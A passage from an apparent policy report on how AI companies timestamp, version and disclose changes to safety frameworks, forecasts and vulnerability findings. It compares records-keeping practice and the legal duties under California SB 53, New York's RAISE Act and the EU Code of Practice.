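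She could still keep eight complete lists under eight names and abandon seven of them. A scorer can refuse any list whose owner was not publicly identified before the outcome. This is practical for research institutes and companies, but much less so for anonymous accounts. Birkholz and colleagues similarly advise readers of their logs not to accept a signed statement unless they can find a receipt for it from a log they trust.

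### Anthropic's sealed security findings

It is unclear how many AI forecasters or forecasting platforms seal their predictions. Anthropic has used the method on a large scale, but for security flaws that its models find in other people's software. The company has a good reason to delay publishing these flaws, because doing so before the software's maintainers have fixed them would help attackers.

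The first sealed documents came with the April 2026 post *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026). More than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unfixed, so the post listed hashes of 15 reports and working attacks instead of the documents. Anthropic promised to replace each hash with a link to the document within 135 days of reporting the flaw. Carlini and colleagues noted that the hashes proved nothing about the contents and that the files "could be empty".

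In May Anthropic opened a public ledger for such findings. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a mailing-list post from the next day, quoted the ledger's opening total of 1,596 disclosed flaws in 281 projects. By 2 November the ledger had 7,349 entries, according to Anthropic (2026). Each entry starts as a hash and a date, and Anthropic adds details as it reports the flaw and the waiting period ends. Anthropic does not list a random value among the hashed contents, but a long technical description and the hash of a working attack are much harder to guess than a percentage.

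The ledger has some of the features that would stop a selective forecaster. Anthropic promises in *About this dashboard* (2026) never to remove a hash, and it leaves withdrawn entries visible. The ledger's design doesn't enforce this, but anyone who saves a copy can check that the next one still contains the old hashes.

The ledger is complete only for findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidate findings by November, about five times the number of entries, and candidates discarded early may not have a hash. Readers therefore cannot use the ledger to confirm Anthropic's figure that 94.2% of the findings reviewed by outside firms were real.

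Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked the ledger for VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws. He found more withdrawn or duplicate entries (247) than fixed flaws (202), and took this as a reason to doubt Anthropic's accuracy figure, then 91.4%. This is weak evidence if Anthropic was already using its November definitions, because under those it also marks an entry as withdrawn when it edits the details and issues a new hash. Readers cannot tell from the label alone whether a finding was wrong or just reworded.

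Garrity's complaint about dates is stronger. Anthropic had made only two bulk updates to the ledger in the months since it opened, so a flaw it confirmed in June might have had no public hash until late August. In the May version of its *Disclosure ledger*, Anthropic had said that it published each hash "immediately as proof of possession". The dashboard's introduction said at the time that the hashes could prove a finding's "existence and commitment date".

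By November Anthropic had replaced this with a more modest description. Its dashboard now carries a warning that the "date committed" comes from the company's own records and can be earlier than the day the company computed or first listed the hash. The new wording is more accurate. The list of changes on the About page includes an explanation of why three totals fell between October and November, but it omits the change in wording.

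Each update also carries a checksum, a single hash of all the data behind the page. A trusted timestamp on that checksum would show that every entry in the update existed by a certain time, without relying on Anthropic's records. Anthropic or any reader who saved the data could get one free from OpenTimestamps.

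## How version histories and records management keep revisions visible

Outsiders need web archives and timestamps largely because publishers overwrite their old pages. Publishers can remove most of that need by keeping every version available themselves. The World Wide Web Consortium has long done this with its technical standards, each of which opens with links to the dated version, the latest version and the previous one.

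### A working arrangement

Suppose Alder, the invented company, revises its testing policy from version 2.0 to version 2.1. It saves the new text as a separate file, at an address that includes "2.1", and prints the version number and effective date in the text. It then redirects the general address it gives customers to the new file. A program compares the two files and produces a redline. Someone who worked on the revision lists each material change, with the old rule, the new rule and whether the commitment became stronger or weaker. The file for version 2.0 stays at its original address.

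| Part | What a reader can find with it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| An address for each version | The exact text that an older article or contract cited | A file that the publisher replaced at that address |
| A general address for the latest version | The rule in force now | Any sign that the rule has changed |
| A number and date in the file | Which version a loose copy is | A false date, or two files with the same number |
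| A redline | Every difference in wording between two files | Which differences matter, and clauses that moved to another document |
| A list of material changes with direction | Which promises became weaker or stronger | Whatever its writer left out |
| The old files | The evidence for checking the redline and the list | Versions that the publisher never labelled |

The old files are the most valuable part, because readers can use them to mark up and list the changes themselves. Zhu also keeps earlier versions in the collection of safety frameworks, adding a new row when a company replaces a document and leaving the earlier row in place. Zhu records corrections to the coding in a public file, with the date, the affected row and the reason.

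Anthropic comes close to this arrangement with its Responsible Scaling Policy. In late May 2026, its updates page linked to all eight versions it had issued, each with an effective date, and to redlines for four of them. In version 3.4, Anthropic commits to publishing each new version by its effective date, recording the differences in a changelog and keeping the current version on its website. But the clause doesn't mention earlier versions, so Anthropic could apparently remove them all without breaking it.

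The changelog also gives the least detail about version 3.0, the largest revision. That entry is two sentences long and refers readers to the announcement on Anthropic's website for a summary of the changes. If the company edited or moved that announcement, readers could learn almost nothing about the revision from the changelog.

### Three accounts of one revision

When Anthropic issued version 3.1 of its policy on 2 April 2026, it described the changes in a redline, in the policy's changelog and on the updates page. Zhu assumes for other revisions that a redline reports every change, but tested that assumption on this one by tracing 61 commitments. Fifty-six had not materially changed, four had become weaker and one was new.

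The redline marked all five material changes. A reader with only the two prose accounts would have missed two of them if vague mentions count as silence, and one if they don't.

The prose accounts also differ from each other. On the updates page, Anthropic described two changes to the policy, a clearer threshold for AI that speeds up AI research and a statement that the company remained free to pause development even where the policy did not require it. It wrote that neither change significantly affected the policy's substance. In the changelog, Anthropic acknowledged that the new threshold involved "some substantive changes". It also listed a third change, to how it uses internal feedback on its Risk Reports, its published assessments of the danger from its models.

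The changelog entry on internal feedback does not show whether the rule became stricter or looser. The remaining change, which appears in neither prose account, concerned the models that Anthropic compares with an internal model when deciding whether a Risk Report must cover the internal model. Only one of the five material changes was an addition, so at least one of these two changes weakened a commitment.

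The redline doesn't show the direction of those two changes either. It marks 15 passages, and readers have to work out for themselves that nine make up the five material changes and the other six are editorial, such as the new date. That is easy enough with 15 passages. The test was also small, and its main result was almost certain in advance, since a program that marks every difference will mark the material ones. The more useful finding is that two prose summaries of a minor revision omitted a material change and disagreed about how substantive another was.

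A redline is much less helpful when a company rewrites the whole document. A comparison of versions 2.2 and 3.0 of Anthropic's policy would probably show most of the old text struck out and most of the new text underlined, without matching the clauses that had moved. When British lawmakers combine several old statutes into one, they publish a table of destinations, which lists each old provision and where it went. A company could do the same for its commitments, marking those that have no successor as "withdrawn".

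A list of changes can be short and still give both the old rule and the new one. For version 3.4, Anthropic wrote that it would share fully unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, "rather than with all regular-clearance Anthropic staff", and then gave its reasons. Six weeks earlier, in the entry for version 3.3, Anthropic had written only that it had revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". Microsoft was similarly vague when it wrote that it was adjusting its "update cadence" to fit regulatory obligations. Zhu found that the company had gone from discussing improvements to its framework every six months to doing so at least every twelve months.

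Even a published explanation can go unnoticed if it is in the wrong place. A journalist missed Anthropic's explanation when writing about its dropped evaluation promise in Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. The company could prevent such mistakes by repeating the full list of material changes wherever it announces a revision.

### A changelog without its texts

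In December 2025 Anthropic announced that its Frontier Compliance Framework was publicly available. The table shows the framework's changelog alongside the texts that were still on the portal when Zhu collected the files.

| Version | Date | What the changelog reports | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 December 2025 | Initial version | Withdrawn |
| 1.1 | 2 March 2026 | Revised risk tiers in all four risk categories, and new early tiers for harmful manipulation | Withdrawn |
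| 1.2 | 8 June 2026 | Revised thresholds for automated AI research and for chemical and biological weapons | Withdrawn |
| 2 | 24 July 2026 | Revised the threshold for automated AI research again | Available |

Version 1 was the text in force when California's law took effect on 1 January 2026, so anyone who wanted to judge Anthropic's conduct that January would need it. According to the March entry, the company revised the risk tiers to match its evolving view of the threats. The entry does not include whether the tiers became stricter, and the public cannot find out because the texts from before and after the revision are gone.

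The June revision is a little easier to reconstruct because its entry on chemical and biological weapons uses almost the same words as the entry for version 3.3 of the scaling policy, which has a public redline. If Anthropic made the same edit to both documents, that redline shows what changed. This is a reasonable guess, but nobody can confirm it without the missing text.

The withdrawal is not evidence that Anthropic wanted to hide anything, because a company may show only the current document on a portal to keep customers from relying on an old one by mistake. Marking the old files as superseded could also prevent this.

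Anthropic handles its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals for its safety work, much better. It keeps an archive of all previous goals and has said it will try to avoid making goals less ambitious just because it cannot carry them out. A later copy of the page includes a numbered list of changes with reasons. In one entry, Anthropic explained that it had come to doubt that isolated computer networks were feasible within the next year or two, though it still planned to complete the first phase of that work. In July 2026, it counted a separate document, the Advanced AI Framework, as meeting its goal of a roadmap for policymakers. Because the archive is public, readers can look up the original goal and judge whether the document meets it.

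### OpenAI's Model Spec

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how it intends its models to behave, and it also contains promises about the company's own conduct. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), these include a promise never to use system messages to deliberately compromise a model's objectivity in products such as ChatGPT. The post also compares the Spec to published law and argues that published rules "constrain change by requiring any change to be explicit".

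OpenAI has built a fairly complete version history for its Model Spec. The latest text is always at one general address, and individual versions have addresses that contain their dates. Naftiko's *OpenAI Model Spec* (2026), a third-party page last edited in January 2026, links to the version of 27 October 2025, although OpenAI had issued another in December. Readers of that page can see which version it refers to, but they might not realise that a newer one exists.

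OpenAI also keeps the source text on GitHub, a site for storing and comparing versions of files, with an archive of every released version from 12 February 2025 onwards. The archive leaves out the first version, from 2024. With the February release, OpenAI placed the new text in the public domain. Anyone may copy and republish it, so a complete set of versions can survive even if OpenAI deletes its own.

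At the same time, OpenAI said it would no longer write a blog post for every update. It has described several later updates in its release notes, some more precisely than others. In September 2025 OpenAI explained that it had renamed the top level of authority in the Spec from Platform to Root and placed it above System, which had previously been equal to it. That is enough for a reader to understand what changed. The notes for October and December 2025 each end with a line about minor edits and clarifications, and the note for August 2026 mentions "a few other small changes and copy edits". Readers have to compare the texts to judge whether those changes were small.

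The October 2026 rewrite of the Spec is harder to trace. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) republishes OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values, adjusted "some behavioral defaults" and removed most of its detailed guidance on style. The note does not identify the defaults. OpenAI also replaced "the assistant" with "GPT" throughout, so a word-by-word comparison will show many trivial changes. A reader could hide most of them by making the same replacement in the old text first.

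The date on a release note also doesn't establish when the note was posted. The note about the rewrite is dated 29 October, but Releasebot first recorded it on 6 November. It had recorded another OpenAI note with the same date on 29 October. OpenAI may have posted the note late and given it the date of the revision, or Releasebot may have missed it for a week. In one saved copy of OpenAI's notes page, the only date for the page as a whole is "Updated: 2 days ago".

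Judging models fairly requires old versions of the Spec. OpenAI usually aims for the Spec to describe behaviour zero to three months ahead of the present, so a model can depart from the current version because its training has not caught up. When OpenAI tested its models against the Spec in March 2026, it acknowledged that measuring older models against newer policies had a small effect on the results. Researchers can remove that effect by testing each model against the version in force when OpenAI released it, at least for models released since February 2025.

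### What records managers would add

A version history shows the public what changed. Records management is broader and ensures that an organisation keeps its evidence, can find it, and destroys it only under agreed rules. The two need separate treatment, and METR (2025) gave record keeping and the changelog separate headings in a framework document based on European and Californian requirements.

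ISO 15489, the international standard for records management, describes four qualities of a trustworthy record. An authentic record is what it purports to be, and the stated person created it at the stated time. A reliable record gives a full and accurate account of what it describes. A record with integrity is complete, and nobody has altered it without authorization. A usable record is one that people can find, open and understand within a reasonable time.

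A company's safety page can have some of these qualities and lack others. Anthropic may have perfect copies of its withdrawn compliance frameworks in its own files, but the public can't use them. A changelog that omits a weakened promise may be authentic and intact but is not a reliable account of the revision. Meta put two different texts online as version 1.1, so the version number alone could no longer establish which text was in force on a given day. The standard allows people to alter or annotate records if the organisation decides who may do so and makes every authorised change traceable.

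A retention schedule sets out how long an organisation keeps each kind of record, what event starts that period, and what happens when it ends. The starting event matters for AI forecasts and commitments. If Alder kept every web page for seven years after publication, then in 2033 it would delete its 2026 forecast about 2050, long before anyone could score it. A better schedule would start the period when the forecast question resolves. For a safety policy, the period might start when the company retires the last model it released under that policy.

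Organisations should also record the disposal of documents at the end of the retention period. A records manager would note what was destroyed, when, under which rule and with whose approval, and would suspend scheduled disposal if a lawsuit or investigation began. For a document published online, the equivalent is a short notice at the old web address, saying, for example, that version 1.1 existed from March to June and naming the rule under which the company removed it. Readers would learn much more from this than from an error page.

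ISO 15489 is voluntary, and a company can comply fully without showing its records to anyone outside. The standard therefore helps an investigator who can demand the files much more than a reader who can see only the website.

### Unalterable storage or an audit trail

American broker-dealers, which trade securities for customers or for themselves, must meet a stricter standard. Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires them to keep some records, such as ledgers, for at least six years and others, including business messages, for at least three. From 1997, a firm that kept these records electronically had to use storage that nobody could overwrite or erase.

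In October 2022 the SEC adopted a second option, which took effect the following January. A firm may now use a system that allows changes, provided that it keeps a complete audit trail of every modification and deletion, including the time of each action and, where applicable, the person responsible. The trail must also hold enough information to recreate the original record. The SEC made the change partly because many firms were keeping an unalterable duplicate solely to satisfy the rule, while doing their work in another system.

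Under the older option, Alder's page from Monday would have stayed unchanged, and Tuesday's text would have been a second record. Under the newer option, the web editor could have changed the sentence about outside testing, but the system would have logged the edit with a time and a name, and an examiner could have recovered Monday's wording. This audit trail shows more about how a change was made, which would help to distinguish a careless edit from a deliberate one. But it depends on the software and the people who administer it. If an administrator can switch off the logging, the edits an examiner most needs to see may go unrecorded.

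Either option preserves only the records that reach the system. In September 2022 the SEC announced penalties of more than $1.1 billion against 16 Wall Street firms whose staff had discussed business in texts and messaging apps that the firms did not preserve. The rule also covers only broker-dealers' records. It would not have prevented the changes to the I/B/E/S database, because Thomson was a data company.

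Regulators can demand the records, but the public normally never sees them. An AI company could use the same kind of storage for its safety pages and let outside auditors inspect the revision history. This would settle disputes over what a page contained without requiring the company to publish every typo correction.

### Whether a visible history changes conduct

Clinical trials are the best test of whether people behave differently when anyone can see their edits. Researchers register a trial's primary outcome, the main result they will measure, so that they can't pick whichever result looks best afterwards. They can edit the entry later, but ClinicalTrials.gov, the American registry, keeps the earlier versions public with their dates.

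In a 2023 *PLOS Medicine* study, Martin Holst and colleagues examined the full registry histories of 1,746 trials at German university medical centres. In 393 of them (23%), the registered primary outcome had changed after the trial began. The researchers then compared a random sample of 292 trials with their published papers.

| Primary outcome in the sampled trials | Trials |
|---|---|
| The paper differed from the latest registry entry | 120 |
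| The paper matched the latest entry, but the entry had changed since the trial began | 41 |
| No change found | 131 |
| **Total** | **292** |

Readers needed the version history to detect the change in 41 trials, or 14% of the sample, because they would have missed it by comparing the paper with only the current entry. Despite the version history, researchers reported the change in the paper for only two of the 161 trials that had one.

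Some of these changes were probably harmless. The researchers counted 67 trials with a major change, such as an added or dropped primary outcome, but a team can have good reasons to change an outcome before it has seen any data. The study did not include registries without public histories for comparison, so it cannot show how many changes the histories deterred.

Some evidence indicates that committing in public beforehand affects results. In a 2015 study, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined large heart-disease trials funded by an American government institute. Before 2000, 17 of 30 trials reported a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Afterwards, when researchers had to register their trials, only 2 of 25 did. This evidence is only suggestive, because other things about medicine and trial methods changed over the same period and the study concerns registration rather than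 visible edits.

Pointing out a discrepancy does not always lead to a correction. Ben Goldacre and colleagues checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals against their registered or planned outcomes. They found 58 trials with problems serious enough to warrant a letter to the journal, and the journals published only 23 of the letters. A similar letter about a safety framework would go to the company that wrote the framework, and a company has even less reason than a journal to publish such a letter.

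Scientific journals generally accept that they should mark corrections to published articles, but many do not show readers a full version history. In *The Existence of Stealth Corrections in Scientific Literature*, René Aquarius and colleagues collected 131 articles from several publishers, dated from 2005 to 2024, that had changed after publication without any notice. The researchers gathered cases that they or other critics had noticed, so the total cannot be used to estimate how common the practice is. The cases do show that a professional norm of marking corrections is not enough to prevent unmarked ones. Aquarius and colleagues recommend that publishers log every change publicly and automatically, so that disclosure does not depend on an editor deciding to write a notice.

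Trial registries already keep public logs of changes, and undisclosed changes are still common there. A public history lets people catch a change, but someone has to check it, and the people responsible have to care what that person finds. A company that posts perfect redlines may not behave differently if nobody reads them.

### What a complete history costs

Publishing every edit can make the important ones hard to find. ConductAtlas recorded a long list of changes to the Claude Sonnet 5 card. Most were trivial, but one added a changelog section, which was more useful to readers than nearly all the others. A publisher can avoid this problem by putting a short list of material changes before the complete redline. The company decides which changes are material and may favour itself, but readers can check its list against the redline. Zhu warns that a company could satisfy a disclosure rule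 in form alone by publishing a redline that marks every edit and leaves readers to find the ones that matter.

Old versions can mislead people who find them through a search engine, so they should carry a prominent label saying that a newer version exists. The publisher should put the label on the web page around the document, since stamping it onto the old file would change the file's hash and make it harder to prove that the text is the original.

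Some text in a superseded policy should not stay public, such as personal information or a description of a security measure that the company still uses. Anthropic redacts its public safety roadmap partly to avoid telling attackers too much about its current protections, and shares the full version with its permanent staff and its board. Privacy and security are legitimate reasons to remove a paragraph, but rarely to remove the whole document.

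The redaction rules that Anthropic adopted for its Risk Reports in July 2026 would also work for old policies. The company discloses each redaction and tries to give a brief reason. In some cases an outside reviewer also reads a nearly complete version and comments publicly on whether the redactions are reasonable and whether they affect any disagreement with the report. Under these rules, an old framework would stay online as a dated file with visible gaps, and someone outside the company would know what was in them.

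A publisher could add a timestamped hash of the complete file, so that any later change to the hidden passage could be detected if a court or regulator asked to see it. If the passage is short, the publisher should add a secret random value to the file before hashing it, as with a sealed forecast.

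## What the law requires when a commitment changes

AI companies keep most of their version histories by choice, but three legal texts regulate how they revise a safety framework. California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will impose almost the same rules from 1 January 2027. In the European Union, a company can sign a code of practice whose safety chapter requires a changelog with every update.

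The table summarises the California statute as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the amended New York text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). "Operations" are the individual calculations a computer performs while training a model.

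| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU Code, safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Not yet in force | Voluntary; the Commission has been able to enforce the underlying law since 2 August 2026 |
| Companies it covers | Those that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and, with affiliates, had revenue above $500 million the year before | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk", which EU law presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
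| What they publish or send | The framework, on their website | The same; a state office may also require a copy | The unredacted framework, to the EU's AI Office; a public summary only if needed to assess or reduce risk |
| Changes that count | A "material modification", with no definition | The same | Any update |
| Deadline | 30 days | 30 days | Five business days after the company confirms the update |
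| What they must explain | A justification for the modification | The same | How and why the framework changed, with a version number and date |
| Old versions | No duty to keep them, but companies must keep redacted passages for five years | The same | No express duty for frameworks; ten years for some technical documents about each model |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

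The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. In a statement that appears in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting explained that they had assumed only 5 to 15 companies would have to meet these obligations. They warned that hundreds of models might soon exceed the threshold of 10²⁵ operations. According to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a company that doesn't sign can show in other ways that it complies with the AI Act, the law behind the Code. The fines are for breaking the Act, so a signatory would not automatically be fined for leaving out a changelog.

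New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text closely follows California's law, with a few differences that could matter. California requires a company to describe how it "approaches" each required topic, such as its danger thresholds, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. If New York's new AI office uses its power to collect frameworks, it will also have its own copy of each version, as the EU's AI Office does.

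Neither state defines "material modification", a gap that DLA Piper (2025), another law firm, pointed out soon after California passed its law. Zhu's definition of a material change applies to a single commitment, whereas the statutes refer to a modification of the whole framework. A company might therefore decide that deleting one promise was too small a change to report. This problem does not arise under the EU chapter, where even a corrected typo counts as an update.

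The 30-day limit can also leave the public with an outdated text. Suppose Alder, the invented company, adopts a weaker testing rule on 1 June and releases a model under it on 15 June. Alder may wait until 1 July to publish the new rule, so its website could show the old one for a month after Alder abandoned it. SB 53 does not settle whether Alder must follow the published version until then.

The two state laws require a company to publish a report on each new model by the time it releases the model. A system card can serve as that report, but neither law requires an account of later edits. Under the EU chapter, an updated model report needs a changelog, a version number and a date, but the full report goes to the AI Office, not the public.

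The EU chapter also covers some forecasts. A signatory must estimate when it expects to have a model in a higher risk tier than any of its existing models, and give the assumptions behind the estimate. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution. Because it is part of the framework, the signatory has to log and date any change to it. But outsiders can score these forecasts only if the signatory publishes them.

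### Enforcement and federal proposals

Only the state's Attorney General can sue under SB 53, and no case over a revised framework appears to have reached the courts. xAI's revision of 30 June 2026 looks like the clearest test so far. Zhu counted 44 material changes in it and found no published account of them. If xAI is large enough for the law to apply, which seems likely, and those changes count as a material modification, it had to publish a justification by 30 July. xAI has also signed the EU's safety chapter, but it could have met that chapter's requirement by sending a changelog only to the AI Office.

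Gallagher argues that a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation does little to deter companies of this size. When Gallagher wrote, Anthropic's revenue was reportedly approaching $20 billion a year, or about $1 million every 26 minutes. A fine of 3% of that revenue would be $600 million.

Congress could also override the state laws, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law does so. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws. Gallagher notes that the recommendations contained no federal requirement for safety frameworks, so adopting them as written could remove the duty to explain a revision without replacing it. Tech Jacks Solutions reports that a bill called the Great American AI Act also includes provisions overriding state laws.

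Transformer's *A secret AI framework won't work* described the status of several other proposals in August 2026. Representative Jay Obernolte wanted a House committee to vote in September on the FRONTIER Act, which he had written with Representative Lori Trahan. A Senate committee's AI framework had stalled. The same committee had approved a child-safety bill for chatbots, but only after Democrats removed the part that would have overridden state laws.

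By then the White House had finished its own framework for testing AI models before release, and had shown it only to the participating companies. Nobody else can tell what those companies agreed to or whether the terms change. A research group had requested the document under freedom-of-information law, and Democratic senators had demanded access.

### How a justification can leave out the change

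A company can give a justification for a change without identifying what changed, as Anthropic did when it revised the risk tiers in its compliance framework in March 2026.

Suppose Alder revises its testing policy and publishes the new text with this explanation: "We have updated our approach to reflect what we have learned and to concentrate on the most serious risks." The explanation might satisfy SB 53. A list of the changes would give readers much more to work with:

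| Old rule | New rule | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| An outside team tests every model before release | An outside team may test new models before release | Weaker |
| Alder repeats its tests every six months | Alder repeats its tests when the risks change materially | Weaker |
| No rule for models that only staff use | Alder tests these models too | New |

The law requires a justification for "that modification", and the Attorney General could argue that Alder's sentence is not one, because nobody can justify a change without saying what it is. This reading is plausible, and a court might accept it. The EU wording is somewhat stronger, since a signatory must describe "how" as well as why its framework changed. Zhu thinks a general line about less prescriptive safeguards would still be enough. But under the Code, measures are to be interpreted according to their purpose, so the AI Office could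 ask for more detail without a change to the text.

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. The ban might apply to a company that called a major weakening of a commitment a clarification. It is harder to apply to a change the company never mentioned, although a partial account can mislead by omission.

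So far there is no sign that the duty to justify revisions has made them easier to follow. On Zhu's strict reading, companies failed to identify 60% of material changes (92 of 153) in the three revisions before SB 53 took effect, and 67% (160 of 239) in the five revisions after.

This is a weak test of the law, as Zhu acknowledges. The later group includes Naver, which may not have trained a large enough model for the law to apply, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which is not the document Anthropic uses to comply. Without them, the later rate is 66% (85 of 129), but that figure comes from only three revisions.

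### Zhu's enumeration duty

Zhu proposes an enumeration duty, under which a company would have to list each material change to a commitment and say whether it strengthened or weakened the commitment. Readers would have to be able to check the list against the old and new texts. The company could still explain its reasons, but the explanation could no longer replace the list.

The argument for this is mostly practical. An outside auditor compares a company's conduct with its promises, and so needs to know when a promise has changed. Companies' own accounts of their changes have not been reliable enough. Even the best of the eight accounts, Google DeepMind's changelog for version 3.1, clearly identified only 14 of the 27 material changes in Zhu's revised count.

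The extra work would be modest because a company has both versions and the people who wrote them, while an outsider has to reconstruct the changes from the files. Anthropic's compliance framework already commits the company to a changelog with justifications within 30 days of a material update, slightly more than SB 53 requires. Zhu also notes that the AI Office receives every update from signatories and could calculate their silent revision rates now, without a new law.

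Zhu's data cannot show that a legal duty would work, because no company has yet been subject to one. The companies in the study chose what to list. A company facing a fine for omissions might be more careful, or it might ask its lawyers to make every entry as bland as possible.

The proposal also needs tightening where Zhu writes that a redline "satisfies the duty mechanically". The redline for version 3.1 of Anthropic's scaling policy did not show the direction of every material change, so a law that accepted a redline alone would undercut its own requirement to show direction.

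### Listing every edit and flagging none

A company could try to meet the duty with a redline that buries a weakened promise among trivial edits, the risk Zhu warns about. A law could prevent this by requiring a short list of material changes as well as the redline.

A company could still describe a weakening as a clarification, and some changes are hard to classify. Across the twelve revisions, 54 of the changes that Zhu counted as weakenings were mixed, and a company would have some reason to dispute calling those weakenings. Letting companies answer "mixed", with a sentence of explanation, would be fairer than forcing a choice.

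The law would also need to define a material change and set a consequence for failing to list one. SB 53 does neither for individual commitments. A lawmaker could adopt something like Zhu's six kinds of change and provide that a weakened commitment takes effect only after the company lists it. Alder would then gain nothing by leaving a weakened commitment off the list, because the original would still bind it.

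### Promising less

A company can also reduce its legal risk by putting fewer commitments in the document the law covers. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, less than two weeks before SB 53 took effect, and did not use its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy to comply.

Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, criticises the result as a "dual-track system". The scaling policy makes detailed promises that are not legally binding. The compliance framework is binding, but it is less detailed and defines risk tiers without committing Anthropic to particular safeguards. Gallagher expects other companies to copy Anthropic because of its reputation for safety. The framework can still comply with SB 53, because the law sets few standards for what a framework must contain. According to the California Assembly's analysis of the bill, developers only have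 to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks.

When Anthropic published the compliance framework, it said the document was for SB 53 and other regulations. The scaling policy would remain voluntary and describe what the company considered best practice, which might go further than the law or differ from it. This motive for having two documents is reasonable, because a company that could be penalized for missing its own deadlines may prefer not to set ambitious ones. In 2024, for example, Anthropic reported that it had finished a round of tests three days late. If that deadline had been in its legal framework under SB 53, even that small lapse could have exposed it to a penalty.

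Gallagher's objection still matters, because the public has lost something if the promises it cares about most are outside the law. Anthropic removed its unilateral pause commitment from the scaling policy two months later. If the commitment had been in its legal framework, SB 53 would have required Anthropic to justify the change but would not have prevented it. The scaling policy is not completely outside the law, though, because the ban on misleading statements covers how a company manages catastrophic risk generally. Anthropic could face a penalty for falsely claiming to have followed a safeguard in its voluntary policy.

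Anthropic's choice is not strong evidence against requiring companies to list each change. The company made it under a law that required only a justification, and probably did so more because of the threat of a penalty for breaking its own framework than because of the work of explaining revisions. Zhu's counts also give little evidence that companies promised less once the law applied. Added commitments rose from 40 in the three revisions before 2026 to 111 in the five later ones, while the number weakened, removed or relocated was almost unchanged, at 94 and then 93. However, Meta alone accounts for 57 of the later additions.

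The more serious problem is that if lawmakers amended SB 53 to require companies to list each change, the requirement would apply to Anthropic's compliance framework but not to the 86 material changes in version 3.0 of its scaling policy. Lawmakers could extend the requirement to every safety policy a company publishes, but some companies might then publish fewer.

Gallagher would prefer minimum standards that companies do not write themselves. In American accounting, an independent board sets the rules and the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees the board. Dean Ball, whom Gallagher cites for the opposing view, has argued that the technology is changing too quickly for policymakers to define the best standards, and that SB 53's flexibility may be an advantage. A duty to list changes avoids some of this disagreement, because lawmakers can require a company to report a change without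 deciding which safeguards it should have.

### Deception law

American law already prohibits businesses from deceiving consumers, whichever document contains the misleading claim. In 2004, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer-protection agency, applied this principle to a promise revised by Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading programme. Gateway's privacy policy had promised not to sell or rent customers' personal information without their consent. According to the FTC, the company began renting it to marketers in April 2003, then rewrote the policy that June to allow this.

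The FTC alleged that Gateway had acted deceptively by breaking its original promise, and unfairly by applying the new policy to information that people had provided under the old one. It also alleged that Gateway had broken a promise to notify customers of the change. Gateway settled, giving up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals and agreeing to get customers' consent before applying future material changes to information it already held.

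The case depended on dates. Someone who had only the June policy would have thought the April rentals were allowed.

In February 2024, FTC staff applied similar reasoning to AI, warning in a blog post that a company might break the law if it started using customers' data to train AI and disclosed this only through a quiet, retroactive change to its terms. A staff blog post does not bind a court, and the agency can take it down. *Wired* reported in October 2025 that the FTC had removed several posts about AI from that period, so anyone who plans to rely on the warning should keep a dated copy.

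These precedents fit safety commitments only partly. Gateway's customers had already handed over their information and could not take it back when the terms changed. If a company drops a testing promise for future models, its customers can usually stop using the product. A closer parallel would be a business that signed a long contract for a model because the developer promised to keep certain safeguards, which the developer then removed. The FTC would also have to show that the promise mattered to customers' decisions, which is harder when the promise is in a technical policy that few of them have read.

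State attorneys general have similar powers and have begun using them against OpenAI. EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) describes Florida's 1 June suit, which alleged that the company had marketed ChatGPT as safe while the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice and helped users plan killings. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), they want changes to ChatGPT, civil penalties and damages, and some also want limits on self-improving AI.

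The states suing OpenAI allege that it misled people into thinking ChatGPT had received adequate safety testing, according to the Associated Press story *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into the product and would keep improving the product. As the news agencies describe the suits, the states object to what OpenAI told the public but do not accuse it of quietly changing its promises.

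The Associated Press noted that the allegations might all concern events before August 2026, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger protections. The states answered that the new version was not clearly any safer. A court may therefore have to compare an assurance with how the product worked in the month OpenAI gave it, without considering protections added later.

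### Proving what a page said

To win a deception case over a web page, a state has to prove what claim was on the page, when it was there, and that it was misleading at the time. Suppose Alder released a model on 20 February without outside testing. Its website once promised that an outside team would test every model. An archive captured the page with that promise on 10 February and without it on 1 March.

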